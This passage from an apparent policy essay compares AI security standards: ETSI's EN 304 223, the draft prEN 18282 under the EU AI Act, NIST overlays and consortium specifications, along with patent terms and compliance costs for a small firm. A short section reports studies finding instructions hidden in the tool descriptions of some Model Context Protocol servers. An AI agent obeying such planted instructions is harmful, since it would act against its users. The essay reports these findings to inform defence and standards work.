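| April 2025 | Technical specification, TS 104 223 | ETSI's committee on securing AI |
| 8 September–8 December 2025 | Combined public enquiry and vote | National standards bodies |
| December 2025 | Publication as EN 304 223 | ETSI |
| 30 September 2026 | Deadline for national adoption | National standards bodies |

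The technical specification takes its 13 principles and much of its wording straight from the code, which is probably why ETSI needed only two and a half months to produce it. The UK official Hall explains in *Working towards a European baseline for secure AI* that turning such a specification into a European standard requires a ballot through national bodies such as BSI. ETSI gives the ballot's dates in the standard's history but not the number of votes on each side.

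The last date in the table was the deadline for national bodies to adopt the ETSI standard and withdraw any national standard that conflicted with it, according to ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2026). No consortium has the power to require this, so a national body can keep its own guide even if OWASP publishes a better one.

The principles follow an AI system from design to disposal:

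| Phase | Principles | Example of a requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Design | 1–4 | Give the system only the permissions on other systems that it needs |
| Development | 5–9 | Release hashes of any model components supplied to others |
| Deployment | 10 | Tell users where and how their data will be used and stored |
| Maintenance | 11–12 | Log what the system and its users do |
| End of life | 13 | Securely delete the data of a system taken out of service |

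Each provision uses "shall" for a requirement or "should" for a recommendation. For example, developers "shall" have their models tested before release, and they "should" use independent testers.

Hall describes the requirements as clear and testable, which is true of some of them. A customer can easily check whether a supplier has published a policy for reporting vulnerabilities. It is much harder to check that a supplier has designed its system "to withstand adversarial AI attacks", because the provision doesn't specify which attacks or how often the system may fail. ETSI has a separate document, TS 104 216, on assessing conformance.

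Even the more precise provisions leave technical choices open. The provision on hashes doesn't name an algorithm or file format, or require a signature. A developer could fill these gaps with OpenSSF's signing format and a CycloneDX or SPDX bill of materials. These free specifications give different companies' programs a compatible way to meet the formal standard's provisions.

EN 304 223 cites the OWASP AI Exchange under 10 of its 13 principles, more than any other source. It cites MITRE's catalogue of defences under five and Google's Secure AI Framework under three. It doesn't cite CoSAI, the Cloud Security Alliance, CycloneDX or SPDX. All the references are informative, so a firm can conform to the standard without following any of them.

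### Free to download, but not royalty-free

Anyone can download EN 304 223 for free. Estonia's standards body, EVS, doesn't sell it, and its *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025) points to a free copy. By contrast, DIN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026) offers the draft of prEN 18282 from €149.80.

ETSI keeps the copyright, however, and forbids copying or changing its text without written permission. A consultant who wants to adapt the 13 principles for a client would do better to start from the British code, which is nearly the same. The UK government generally publishes its web pages under the Open Government Licence, which allows adaptation and commercial use with credit.

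ETSI's patent policy is based on FRAND licensing. When ETSI learns of an essential patent, its Director-General asks the owner to promise within three months to grant irrevocable licences on FRAND terms (ETSI, 2022). The owner may require licensees to offer their own patents in return. If an owner refuses before publication, ETSI looks for another technique, and it stops work on the standard if there isn't one. Members must make reasonable efforts to disclose essential patents but don't have to search for them. An owner may choose to charge nothing, but ETSI says in its guide to the policy that it has "no specific preference for any licensing model".

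Patents are unlikely to block requirements as general as those in EN 304 223. The policy would matter more if ETSI standardised a particular method of signing models.

### What prEN 18282 would require

The AI Act requires high-risk systems to resist attempts by outsiders to alter their use, outputs or performance by exploiting vulnerabilities. High-risk systems include many used in recruitment, education and lending. The draft standard prEN 18282 would turn this requirement into a procedure.

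Suppose a company sells a system that scores people who apply for loans. (The Act treats credit scoring as high-risk but exempts systems that detect financial fraud, such as the bank's model in the earlier example.) Under the draft, the company would have to do the following:

1. Describe where the system runs, who can reach it and what needs protection.
2. Identify the weaknesses and threats specific to AI. The system might retrain every month on repayment records from several lenders, any of which an attacker could poison.
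3. Decide which of the resulting risks are relevant and include them in the system's overall risk management.
4. Choose measures against each relevant kind of attack.
5. Test the system, for example for resistance to poisoning, against criteria for an acceptable result.
6. Document all of this and give users the instructions they need.

ISO/IEC 27090 covers much the same attacks as prEN 18282 but only offers guidance. Under prEN 18282, an auditor could ask a company for its test results and acceptance criteria. The draft leaves conventional security to other standards, so the company could follow it completely and still lose its model through a stolen password.

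The draft also lets a provider use another technique when one isn't reasonably attainable, if it justifies the choice in its technical documentation, according to CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence*. A provider could therefore use a newer control from the OWASP AI Exchange if it could explain why the control was adequate.

The draft gives much more room to older threats than to recent ones. Data poisoning, model poisoning, evasion, confidentiality attacks and model flaws each get one to three pages of measures. Threats specific to generative AI, including large language models, get about one page in total. Some of the general measures also help against prompt injection, but a company that sells a chatbot would probably need more detailed advice from elsewhere.

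### How a standard gains legal effect

A harmonised standard becomes a means of showing compliance with the AI Act in five steps:

1. The Commission asks CEN and CENELEC for standards that support particular requirements of the Act.
2. Their joint committee, JTC 21, drafts a standard, and the Commission assesses whether the text is suitable. For the AI Act, the Commission makes this assessment before the public enquiry.
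3. National standards bodies comment and vote.
4. CEN and CENELEC publish the approved standard. An annex, called Annex ZA in prEN 18282, shows which clauses correspond to which legal requirements.
5. The Commission publishes a reference to the standard in the EU's Official Journal. Only then does the presumption of conformity apply.

If prEN 18282 completes these steps, authorities will have to presume that a credit-scoring system following it meets the Act's cybersecurity requirement, unless they have evidence that the system falls short. The presumption covers only what the standard covers, so it wouldn't extend to whether the system treats applicants fairly or has adequate human oversight.

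The standard would remain voluntary. A company could follow the OWASP AI Exchange instead and still comply with the Act, but it would have to persuade the authorities itself that its measures were sufficient. A large bank can pay lawyers and engineers to make that argument, but a small supplier is more likely to want a standard that the authorities already accept.

Consortium guidance cannot create the presumption of conformity, because only CEN, CENELEC and ETSI can adopt harmonised standards, which they do at the Commission's request. Consortia can contribute text through a liaison, as OWASP did. But following an OWASP guide with the same requirements as prEN 18282 would not give a firm the presumption.

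A European standard doesn't automatically create the presumption either. EVS lists no related directive or regulation in its catalogue entry for EN 304 223. ETSI's *A world first* (2026) describes the standard as "positioned to support implementation" of the Act's cybersecurity provisions, and ETSI has published a comparison with the Act. The standard and the comparison could help a company prepare its evidence, but neither has legal effect of its own.

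If the standards bodies don't deliver, the Commission can adopt common specifications, which are its own technical requirements and carry the same presumption of conformity. The European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, has asked whether the Commission would use them to replace deficient AI standards. Common specifications could also draw on consortium material, but their legal effect would again come from the Commission's decision.

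### Why prEN 18282 is late

DIN's *Artificial intelligence* dates the project to 5 November 2024, although the working group already had a draft early that year. The enquiry was due to begin by 27 August 2025 but opened on 7 May 2026, more than eight months late.

One reason for the delay is that the Commission reviewed the working draft and found that it needed changes before it could serve as a harmonised standard. The drafters then undertook a comprehensive rewrite, according to the European Trade Union Confederation's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025). Commission officials blamed delays across the AI Act standards largely on a shortage of technical expertise.

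To save time, CEN and CENELEC decided in October 2025 that AI standards due in the last quarter of 2026 could skip the separate formal vote if the enquiry vote was positive, according to a summary by Longterm Wiki. prEN 18282 is now planned for publication on 12 January 2027, so it isn't clear whether it can still skip the formal vote.

In Germany the enquiry closed on 15 July 2026. CEN-CENELEC's catalogue entry doesn't record the result, and Portail Qualité, Luxembourg's official quality portal, lists the standard as still under development.

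A negative vote would not necessarily end the project. The enquiry on prEN 18286, a standard for quality management under the same Act, closed in January 2026. ETUC's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026) reported that the draft failed on both required counts, the number of countries in favour and their share of the population. The committee had 1,288 comments to deal with and scheduled a five-day meeting in London to discuss disputed ones. Portail Qualité now lists the standard as published in 2026.

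The delay matters less than it would have done because the EU has postponed the rules for high-risk systems. Most of them would have applied from 2 August 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The amending regulation took effect on 27 July, six days before that date, as Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules* explains. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates:

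| Type of high-risk system | Rules apply from |
|---|---|
| Stand-alone systems, for example in recruitment, education or biometrics | 2 December 2027 |
| Systems embedded in regulated products | 2 August 2028 |

The Commission first proposed to tie the start of the rules to the availability of standards and other support. The final law sets fixed dates instead, so companies now bear the risk of further delays to the standards. If CEN and CENELEC publish prEN 18282 on schedule and the Commission cites it at once, the credit-scoring company will have almost eleven months to apply it. If the citation comes after December 2027, the company will at first have to show compliance without the presumption of conformity.

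### Consortium specifications in public procurement

A consortium can gain a more limited kind of recognition under Regulation 1025/2012, the EU's law on standardisation. The Commission can identify technical specifications developed outside the formal standards bodies, and public buyers may then cite them in their tenders. The main purpose is to let systems from different suppliers work together. The Commission can act on a member state's proposal or on its own initiative, but it first consults a platform of governments, industry and standards bodies.

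The organisation behind the specification must be a non-profit that makes decisions openly and by consensus. The specification must be available on reasonable terms, have market acceptance and not conflict with European standards. Holders of essential patents must license them on FRAND terms or for free, so the Commission's approval doesn't mean a specification is royalty-free. The Commission identified Universal Business Language 2.1, an OASIS format for electronic orders and invoices, in 2014.

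CycloneDX would be a plausible candidate, because Ecma is not a formal standards body under the Regulation and many suppliers' tools already support the format. A ministry would then have more legal certainty when asking bidders for CycloneDX files. SPDX 2.2.1 doesn't need this route, since it is already an ISO/IEC standard. Showing market acceptance might be difficult for OpenSSF's signing format while its best-known users are companies that helped write it. Guidance such as CoSAI's papers is a poor fit because it doesn't define how products work together.

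Identification would only make it easier for public buyers to name the specification; it would not give suppliers a presumption of conformity with the AI Act. In May 2025 the Commission announced that it would revise the Standardisation Regulation, partly to speed up European standardisation, and planned a proposal for 2026.

### NIST: text that others can build on

NIST's publications on AI security don't go through a national vote, and following them doesn't give a presumption of conformity. NIST staff usually publish a draft, collect comments and decide on the final text themselves. Work by US government employees has no copyright in the United States, so people there can copy, change and sell it without permission, though the US government may still claim copyright abroad. As with CC0, the lack of copyright doesn't give anyone patent rights.

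NIST's documents are influential anyway. ETSI's standard EN 304 223 cites NIST's AI Risk Management Framework and the agency's catalogue of attacks on machine learning. ETSI has also compared the standard with NIST's Cyber AI Profile, which applies NIST's general cybersecurity framework to AI.

NIST's most detailed security catalogue is Special Publication 800-53, a list of more than a thousand controls and enhancements. US federal agencies must use it to protect their systems, and cloud companies that sell to those agencies undergo assessments based on it. Many controls have blanks for each organisation to fill in. In one, the organisation names software that it must block from being installed unless the software has a valid digital signature from an approved source.

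An overlay adapts this catalogue to a particular situation by selecting controls, filling in their blanks and adding requirements. An AI overlay, for instance, could add model weights to the files that need a signature. An auditor who already knew the control would only have to learn the addition. In August 2025 NIST announced plans for AI overlays covering five uses: generative AI, predictive AI, single agents, groups of agents and AI development.

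Other groups can write overlays too, such as the SL5 standard of May 2026. It is named after the highest of five security levels for model weights that RAND, a US research organisation, described in a 2024 report. A laboratory at SL5 should be able to defeat most top-priority operations by the most capable state attackers. The SL5 Task Force wrote its standard as an overlay on SP 800-53, so it didn't have to draft a complete catalogue of ordinary security measures. It didn't need NIST's permission to use the catalogue, whereas a group reproducing the controls in ISO/IEC 27001 would need a licence. But doing so doesn't give the SL5 standard NIST's endorsement or make it binding on any laboratory.

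NIST has chosen mainly to support other organisations' standards for agents rather than write a complete one itself. In February 2026 it launched an AI Agent Standards Initiative to encourage industry-led standards and open protocols, and to research agents' security and identity. This could help consortia such as CoSAI, which is already working on agents' credentials.

### Speed and legitimacy

The Model Context Protocol, which connects agents to outside tools, appeared in November 2024, and CoSAI published its security guide to the protocol 14 months later. JTC 21 formally began its cybersecurity project, prEN 18282, in the same month the protocol appeared. On the current schedule, that standard will take 26 months and include about a page on generative AI. ISO/IEC 27090 took about four years. CoSAI was faster, but still slow given how quickly companies connected agents to their e-mail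 and databases.

Formal standards can be quick. ETSI adopted EN 304 223 just over ten months after the British code, and almost 19 months after the government's consultation began. The national bodies' enquiry and vote took three of those months. ETSI had the advantage of starting with a finished text, and it didn't have to meet the Commission's conditions for a harmonised standard.

General requirements also stay useful longer than lists of attacks. None of the 13 principles is specifically about agents, but the rule that a system gets only the permissions it needs would have applied to the agent in the first example, which used a stored password to enter the billing system. Formal bodies can reasonably leave new attack techniques to guidance that volunteers can correct within days.

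ETSI argues that broad collaboration produces technically better standards that more organisations will adopt. The vote on prEN 18286 is better evidence for the value of slow consensus than ETSI's own account. Countries that objected to the draft could block it, a power individual OWASP contributors don't have, and the committee had to respond.

A mistake in a harmonised standard can also do more harm. If the OWASP AI Exchange recommends a weak defence, someone can correct the page, and no company has gained a legal advantage from the mistake. A weak defence in prEN 18282 could help unsafe systems throughout the EU gain a legal presumption that they are secure, so several more months of review is reasonable.

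But much of the time that prEN 18282 has taken was lost to a shortage of experts and a draft that the Commission found unsuitable, rather than spent on reaching consensus. Those delays did not make the standard more legitimate. The process is also less open than national voting might suggest. According to the European Ombudsman, JTC 21 shares its minutes and attendance lists only with participants, and the Commission has cited data protection and copyright as reasons for not publishing the minutes. The Ombudsman opened an inquiry after a complaint from Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns for transparency. Anyone can see who changed a sentence in the OWASP AI Exchange, but the public cannot do this for most of the work on prEN 18282.

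The formal bodies could become faster without weakening national votes if they recruited more specialists at the start and the Commission assessed drafts before the experts had spent a year on text they would have to rewrite.

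## Do royalty-free terms help smaller firms?

The usual argument for royalty-free standards is that they help small firms most. A ten-person company has no patent lawyer and no patents to trade, whereas two large companies that need each other's techniques can swap licences and pay little or nothing. Under FRAND terms, the small company has to find out who holds essential patents and negotiate a price with each holder. It usually can't compare that price with what its rivals pay, because most licences are confidential. The search and negotiations cost a small firm about as much as a large one, which can spread the cost over far more sales.

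The fear of being sued may matter even more. Business customers often require a software supplier to cover their losses if someone accuses the product of infringing a patent. One such case could ruin a small supplier, even if it would eventually have won. A royalty-free promise removes the need to search for patents and negotiate licenses, as well as the threat of a lawsuit, at least for patents held by the companies that made the promise.

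Some products could hardly exist without royalty-free terms. Anyone may copy free software, so its developers can't count the copies or pass on a charge for each one. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, estimated in 2018 that it would owe $9.75 million a year for the AVC video standard if Cisco didn't supply it with a licensed program at no charge.

All of this is convincing where essential patents exist and their holders want money. In AI security, a small firm's costs mostly lie elsewhere.

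### What a ten-person firm would spend

Suppose a firm with ten employees sells an AI agent that books appointments for dental practices. A large chain of practices wants evidence that the agent is secure, including an outside certificate. The table shows estimates of the firm's first-year costs. The prices for texts and registration are published. The other figures are assumptions, with staff time at €60 an hour.

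| Item | Cost | Basis | Effect of free terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final draft of ISO/IEC 27090 and draft of prEN 18282 | €383 | DIN's lowest prices | Free texts would remove it |
| Patent royalties | None known | | Royalty-free promises help to keep it at zero |
| Reading the OWASP AI Exchange | €1,150 | 383 pages at 3 minutes each | None |
| Answering the Cloud Security Alliance's questionnaire | €6,400 | 320 questions at 20 minutes each | Indirect |
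| Building and documenting the defences | €14,400 | 30 working days | Free software saves some time |
| Outside security test | €8,000 | Assumed | None |
| Automated scoring and registration | $595 plus at least €600 | The Alliance's prices | None |
| Auditor | €12,000 | Assumed | None |

The total is about €43,000, and the two texts account for less than 1% of it. If every assumed figure were halved, their share would still be under 2%. Reading the free OWASP guide costs the firm three times as much as buying both drafts. Joining CoSAI would add $6,300 a year, but the firm can use its documents without joining.

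Other people may shorten free text, translate it or build it into a tool, a benefit the table understates. The firm could load the whole OWASP guide into an AI assistant and have it draft answers to the questionnaire. If that cut the time per question from 20 minutes to 10, the firm would save €3,200, more than eight times the price of the two drafts.

Paid standards are harder to use in AI systems. DIN's sales arm reports that many companies want to feed standards into their own AI systems, according to *The end of the “paywall” for standards?*, an article from KAN, a German commission on workplace safety standards. DIN is developing its own AI assistant for searching standards. A company that bought a single copy for its staff to read may need a further licence before it can load the text into its own system. A royalty-free patent policy doesn't provide this copyright permission, which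 is the one that would save the most staff time.

### Where a patent could matter

Patents hardly matter for the guidance that the dental firm follows. But patent promises are valuable for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), CycloneDX bills of materials and OpenSSF signatures, because the firm has to implement these exactly for its customers' programs to work with them.

The royalty itself might be small. Sisvel, which licenses patents on behalf of their owners, set a rate of €0.32 for each device that has a screen and uses the AV1 video format. If someone charged as much per user for a signature format, a firm with 2,000 users would owe €640. A lawyer would probably charge more than that to check whether the demand was justified.

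The promise is therefore valuable mainly as a kind of insurance. Suppose a patent claim would cost the firm €50,000 in legal fees and settlement, and the chance of a claim is 1% a year. A promise that removed the whole risk would be worth €500 a year on average. If the chance were 5%, it would be worth €2,500. A small firm should value the promise at more than this average, because it might not survive a year with a claim.

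Nobody seems to have measured that chance for AI security specifications. It is probably lower for a bill of materials than for TRACE.

### What researchers have measured

No published study appears to isolate the effect of royalty-free terms on small firms' use of AI security standards. Such a study would be difficult to design because most of the specifications are free and only a few years old, so there is no similar group with royalties to compare them with. There also seem to be no surveys of which AI security frameworks small firms know and use.

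Research on other standards gives some indirect evidence. In *Competing on Standards?*, Simcoe, Graham and Feldman (2009) studied lawsuits over patents that companies had disclosed to 13 standards organisations. Small firms sued more often after disclosing a patent than before, while the rate for large firms stayed the same or fell. Small firms thus include some that enforce patents on standards as well as some that need protection from them. The study covers patents from many technologies and does not directly measure who adopts a free specification.

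Price is also only one of several obstacles. *SME Access to European Standardization* (2009), a study by De Vries, Blind and colleagues for CEN and CENELEC, examined the difficulties small firms have with standards. A firm must first know that standards matter to it, then find the right one, obtain it, understand it and apply it. Free terms help a firm obtain the standard and, if they allow adaptation, perhaps understand it.

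Cyber Essentials, a British government scheme, has a short list of basic cybersecurity protections that anyone can download for free. But only 12% of businesses in the government's 2024 survey of cyber security breaches were aware of the scheme. Most British businesses are very small, so the figure mainly reflects them. These firms are unlikely to be more aware of AI security guides, though those that sell AI products have more reason to look for one.

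### AV1 and the claims of outsiders

AV1 is the best-known recent attempt to make a royalty-free specification in a heavily patented field. Amazon, Cisco, Google, Intel, Microsoft, Mozilla and Netflix announced the Alliance for Open Media in September 2015, six weeks after a patent pool published its prices for HEVC. The consortium released AV1 in March 2018.

The consortium's members took unusual care over patents. Two separate parties had to confirm that a technique didn't infringe competitors' patents before it could go into the format. If a patented technique had no alternative, the consortium invited its owner to join. Contributors license their patents to everyone free of charge, and anyone who sues over the format loses the licences. A legal defence fund can help smaller members and users if a patent holder sues them.

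Chrome, Firefox and Android support AV1, as do chips from AMD, Apple, Intel, NVIDIA and Qualcomm. The free licence doesn't fully explain this wide adoption, because AV1 also compresses better than AVC, and the consortium's members control many of the browsers, phones and video services on which a format depends. But Mozilla and other makers of free software could adopt AV1 without finding a sponsor to pay for it.

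Outsiders nevertheless demanded payment. Sisvel announced a pool of AV1 patents in 2019 and the next year began selling licences for patents from Philips, Ericsson, Dolby and others. Avanci, another pool operator, followed in 2023 with a programme for streaming services. In March 2026 Dolby sued Snap, the company behind Snapchat, in the United States and Brazil. Two months later the patent company Malikie sued the television maker TCL over AV1 patents in Texas.

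None of this proves that AV1 infringes the patents, and the consortium maintains that its approach works. But royalty-free terms don't guarantee that nobody will ever ask a small firm for money. In practice, a firm's small size gives it some protection, since Snap and TCL are much more lucrative targets than a company with ten employees. That protection shrinks as the firm grows, or if a large customer expects the firm to cover patent claims against the customer.

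The comparison probably exaggerates the danger for AI security. Companies have been patenting video compression for decades, and patent holders in that field are used to collecting royalties. A signed manifest of hashes is a much older and simpler idea. But few AI security projects check for patents as thoroughly as AV1's developers did, and few, if any, seem to have a defence fund for small users.

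### The Model Context Protocol and its servers

Anthropic published MCP in November 2024 under the MIT licence, without an express patent promise. Developers adopted it anyway. OpenAI, Google and Microsoft added support within months. When Anthropic handed the protocol to the Agentic AI Foundation in December 2025, it counted more than 10,000 active public servers and 97 million downloads a month of the main programming kits. (An MCP server is a program that offers an agent some tool or source of data, such as a calendar.)

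This benefits the dental firm, which can write one connection to its booking system and offer it to customers who use different models, without asking permission or paying a fee. MCP's adoption also suggests that developers care less about a formal patent promise than lawyers do, or that they trusted Anthropic and its rivals not to charge for something all of them wanted people to use.

Security did not keep pace with adoption. The first version of the protocol had no standard way for a server to check what a user was allowed to do. The March 2025 version added one but left it optional. Hasan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Model Context Protocol (MCP) at First Glance*, scanned 1,899 open-source servers and found ordinary software vulnerabilities in 7.2%. Of the servers they checked for tool poisoning, 5.5% had instructions hidden in a tool's description, which the model reads before deciding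 how to use the tool.

Astrix Security (2025), which sells protection for agents' credentials, examined about 5,200 servers and found that 53% relied on fixed keys or tokens that stay valid for a long time. Only 8.5% used OAuth, a standard method of granting limited access. A thief who copied a fixed key from the dental firm's server could read appointments until somebody noticed the theft and replaced the key.

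These measurements are from 2025, and later servers may be better. They also don't show that free terms made the servers insecure, since a paid protocol might have attracted equally careless programmers. But free terms let thousands of people publish a server in an afternoon, and the licence didn't require them to secure it. CoSAI's guide to MCP security was free too, but many of the servers were already in use when it came out.

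### The 2024 ruling on free access to standards

In the EU, judges have done more than patent policies to reduce what firms pay for standards. The American non-profit Public.Resource.Org and the Irish group Right to Know asked the Commission for copies of four harmonised standards, three of them on toy safety. The Commission refused, partly to protect the copyright holders' commercial interests, and the EU's General Court upheld the refusal.

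The Court of Justice overturned that judgment on 5 March 2024, in case C-588/21 P. It held that harmonised standards form part of EU law because following them gives a legal presumption of conformity. Since people must be able to find out what the law requires of them, the Court found an overriding public interest in disclosing the standards. In *Is it really all about the money*, a commentary on the case, Kanevskaia calls the decision a landmark.

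Euronews' *Court ruling casts doubt on bloc's standards bodies funding* (2024) reported that the applicants' lawyers expected the judgment to bring "a full reset" of European standardisation, because national bodies could no longer sell standards that the Commission had to give away. CEN and CENELEC replied that the judgment left copyright intact and that rules against copying still applied.

So far, CEN and CENELEC's narrower reading has prevailed in practice. KAN reports that 3,614 of their 24,982 European standards were harmonised in early 2026, and that DIN offered 446 of those harmonised standards, about 12%, free of charge. Readers can view them online but must pay to download or print them. SIS, Sweden's standards institute, gives registered users read-only access and reserves all other rights, according to its *Portal for read-only access to national adoptions of specific harmonized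 European standards*.

ISO and IEC sued the Commission in December 2024 because many European standards reproduce theirs. According to the Official Journal of the European Union's *Case T-631/24* (2025), they argued that the Commission should have consulted them and that it had not separately assessed whether the public interest justified disclosing International Standards.

The Court of Justice extended the principle to some ISO standards on 21 April 2026. In the case, a Dutch anti-smoking foundation wanted the authorities to check whether filter cigarettes met EU emission limits, which the law defines through ISO's measurement methods. According to IBF Solutions' *New ruling in the case of ‘Free access to harmonised standards’*, people must have free and effective access to such standards, and the EU must bear the cost. Clarke-Williams (2026) pointed out in *ISO standards that underpin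 EU law must be free to access* that ISO might therefore have to open up many standards. CEN and CENELEC (2026) welcomed the judgment and stressed that the Court had again not ruled on copyright.

In October 2026 the Commission proposed a new Standardisation Regulation that would provide free access to standards. According to EUbusiness' *EU to strengthen standards development to improve EU competitiveness* (2026), dedicated repositories would hold the standards developed under EU law. The proposal would also allow more use, under certain conditions, of technical specifications from outside the formal bodies, which could eventually help consortia. Parliament and the Council still have to approve it. Beyond free access, small-business groups want stronger representation of small firms, which SBS, SMEunited and EBC call for in their *Joint position paper on the proposal for a New Standardisation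 Regulation* (2026). SMEunited also warned in EUbusiness' *New Standardisation Regulation* (2026) that the proposal could confine small firms' role to supporting EU legislation.

The ruling changes little for the dental firm. prEN 18282 is still a draft, so the firm has to buy it to read it. If the Commission cites the finished standard in the Official Journal, the firm should be able to read it for free, but it would need permission to copy the clauses into its manual. The ruling doesn't affect patents or cover ISO/IEC 27090, which the AI Act does not mention.

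Somebody also has to replace any income the standards bodies lose. The employers' federation BusinessEurope (2026) wants the new law to provide a basis for financing harmonised standards. A Commission official said at a hearing in March that the reform aims, among other things, to carry out the Court's rulings, according to a summary by the EU's advisory committee of employers, workers and other groups (EESC, 2026). KAN describes several national approaches. Slovenia uses tax money to make harmonised standards free, while the British, French and Spanish bodies now earn most of their income from certification, test marks and training. DIN has stayed out of certification to protect its neutrality, and reports no financial damage from the ruling so far.

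A small firm should prefer the Slovenian answer. If the text of a standard becomes free and the standards body recovers the lost revenue through certificates, the firm saves on one of its smallest expenses but may pay more for certification, which is one of its largest.

### The case for royalties

Some organisations do research but make no products. The German research organisation Fraunhofer, for example, sold no music players but helped to develop the MP3 audio format and earned royalties on it for years. Under a royalty-free policy, it would have had to give its work away or stay out of the standard. Large manufacturers can afford to license their patents for free because they earn their money on devices, advertising or cloud services. A small research company may have nothing to sell except its patent, so smaller firms do not all have the same interest in royalty-free terms.

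In 2022, European competition officials opened an inquiry into whether the consortium behind AV1 was pressing outside innovators to license essential patents for free, which might have reduced their incentive to innovate. They closed it in May 2023 without deciding whether the consortium had broken the law.

Royalty-free rules can also leave users worse off, because a patent holder that dislikes the rules can refuse to join. It then has made no promise to license its patents, even on FRAND terms. It might have joined a FRAND body and accepted some limit on its price. The dental firm could get free licences from 20 companies and still face a demand for royalties of any size from another.

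AI security depends much less on royalties for funding than video does. Google, NVIDIA and Microsoft pay engineers to write signing formats because they want customers to trust the models and computing they sell. Universities and governments fund much of the research on poisoning and prompt injection. The main specifications mostly combine existing techniques, and there is little sign that the lack of royalties has held them back.

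That reply is weaker for expensive new techniques, such as tamper-resistant hardware for protecting model weights. But a specification can often avoid the conflict by requiring a result, such as a device that resists a defined set of attacks, without prescribing the method. An inventor could then charge for a better method, and a firm that didn't want to pay could use another. This doesn't work for file formats and protocols, because everyone has to implement them the same way. For those, a royalty-free promise is better for small implementers.

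### Length, overlap and certificates

Gekker and colleagues observe that distribution, integration, organisational capacity and cost can delay security measures even when a technical fix exists. At the dental firm, organisational capacity probably means one engineer who also answers customers' calls. That engineer would have the OWASP guide, the Cloud Security Alliance's matrix and ETSI's standard to read before writing any code.

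The documents also overlap, but each has its own terms and structure. All of them deal with poisoned data in some way, so if one customer asks about the OWASP controls, another about ISO/IEC 27090 and a third about the Alliance's matrix, the engineer has to describe the same defence three times. A fourth document, even a free one, wouldn't reduce this work and might add to it.

The most expensive problem is customers who demand certificates. In the example, auditing and registration cost over €12,500, and the text of the standard doesn't affect the auditor's daily rate. The firm might negotiate by offering a small customer a self-assessment and the report of its outside security test, and pay for an audit only when a contract is large enough to justify it. It could also reuse its model provider's evidence, as the Appia Foundation intends, if the customer accepts that.

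The experts whom Gekker and colleagues consulted ranked an AI security resource hub as the most cost-effective of the projects they considered. The hub would be a curated, open collection of trusted tools, guidance and teaching material. For a ten-person firm, the most useful part might be a 20-page starting set listing the controls an appointment agent needs and those the firm could ignore. Its compilers could copy freely from OWASP and, with credit, from CoSAI, but would need permission to include passages from ISO/IEC 27090 or EN 304 223.

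## Who pays, who votes and who can object

The ten-person dental firm can use most of what these groups publish without asking permission. But if a draft contains a requirement that only a large company could meet, the firm needs a way to object, and the groups differ widely in what they offer. Circular A-119 (OMB, 2016), in which the White House's budget office tells federal agencies when to rely on standards from outside the government, includes a useful test for comparing the groups.

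### The five attributes in Circular A-119

A 1995 law requires agencies to use "voluntary consensus standards" in purchasing and regulation instead of writing their own, unless using them would be unlawful or impractical. Under the circular, a body produces such standards if its process has five attributes. The last column gives a hypothetical example of how a group writing a format for signing models could lack each attribute.

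| Attribute | Requirement | Example of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Openness | Interested parties can take part on equal terms and see how the process works | Only the founding company's customers may join |
| Balance | A broad range of parties has a meaningful role, and no single interest dominates decisions | Cloud providers hold nine of the ten votes |
| Due process | The body publishes its rules, gives notice and time for review, shares objections and resolves conflicts fairly | Members receive a 60-page draft the night before the vote |
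| Appeals | Someone impartial hears complaints about procedure | The chair who refused to count a vote also hears the complaint |
| Consensus | There is general agreement, though not necessarily unanimity, after fair consideration of objections | The majority votes down an objection without answering it |

The circular also requires a body whose standard includes patented technology to have a clear policy under which owners license it without discrimination, either for free or for a reasonable royalty. Both FRAND and royalty-free terms therefore meet the condition. A specification with no patent policy, which TRACE appeared to be in August, would fail the condition if it required a patented technique.

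Suppose an agency wants its suppliers to sign their models. If OpenSSF's signing format counts as a voluntary consensus standard, an agency that writes its own format instead must tell OMB why. If it doesn't count, the agency needn't explain, but it may still use OpenSSF's format, because the circular lets agencies use other standards when no suitable consensus standard exists and recommends considering those already widely used in the market.

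The five attributes give a standard an advantage over the government's own text, but agencies can also rely on standards that lack them. OMB asks agencies to consider how closely the standards body's process matched the attributes, whether small firms can comply with the standard, and whether fees keep small firms or public interest groups out of the drafting.

### How the bodies compare

| Body | Host | What a vote costs | Who may contribute | Patent terms |
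|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoSAI | OASIS | $2,600–70,000 a year for companies | Anyone who signs a contributor agreement | Non-assertion covenants, once the board approves a Project Specification |
| OpenSSF | Linux Foundation | $250,000–270,000 a year for a company's own board seat; nothing for contributors electing the technical council | Anyone | Community Specification License by default |
| OWASP AI Exchange | OWASP | There are no votes | Anyone, though the leaders screen authors | None |
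| CycloneDX | OWASP and Ecma | Ordinary membership of Ecma | Ecma members' delegates and invited experts | Royalty-free, except for patents that members exclude |
| SPDX's AI group | Linux Foundation | Nothing; the group decides by consensus | Anyone | Community Specification License |
| Appia Foundation | Linux Foundation | Open only to members | Members | None in its public answers |
| Open Secure AI Alliance | Linux Foundation | Not on its website in September 2026 | Anyone may comment on SAFE | Not on its website in September 2026 |
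| CEN-CENELEC JTC 21 | CEN and CENELEC | Companies cannot buy one; national bodies vote | National experts; liaison organisations may submit text | Royalties allowed |

The rules on objecting are easiest to compare for CoSAI, OpenSSF and JTC 21:

| | CoSAI | OpenSSF | JTC 21 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approving a specification | At least two-thirds of the board in favour and no more than a quarter against | Each project sets its own rule | Enough countries in favour, representing enough of the population |
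| Appeal | To OASIS's administrator, whose own decisions are open to appeal | None in the 2023 charter | National members can appeal |
| What outsiders can see | Archived discussions and notes of meetings | Technical meetings, but not board meetings | Little before the public enquiry |

On paper, CoSAI comes closest to meeting the circular's test. OASIS's rules require all official discussion to take place on public tools, and they let contributors appeal if the board excludes them from a meeting or decision. CoSAI's weak point is balance, because sponsors appoint all but one of the board's members, and most of the premier sponsors sell AI, computing or security products.

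OpenSSF's charter has no appeals procedure. A tied vote in its technical council can go to the governing board, and a tied vote there can go to the Linux Foundation, but a contributor who loses a clear vote has no appeal unless an individual project adds one to its own charter. The AI Exchange would fail more of the test, since its leaders decide what it includes.

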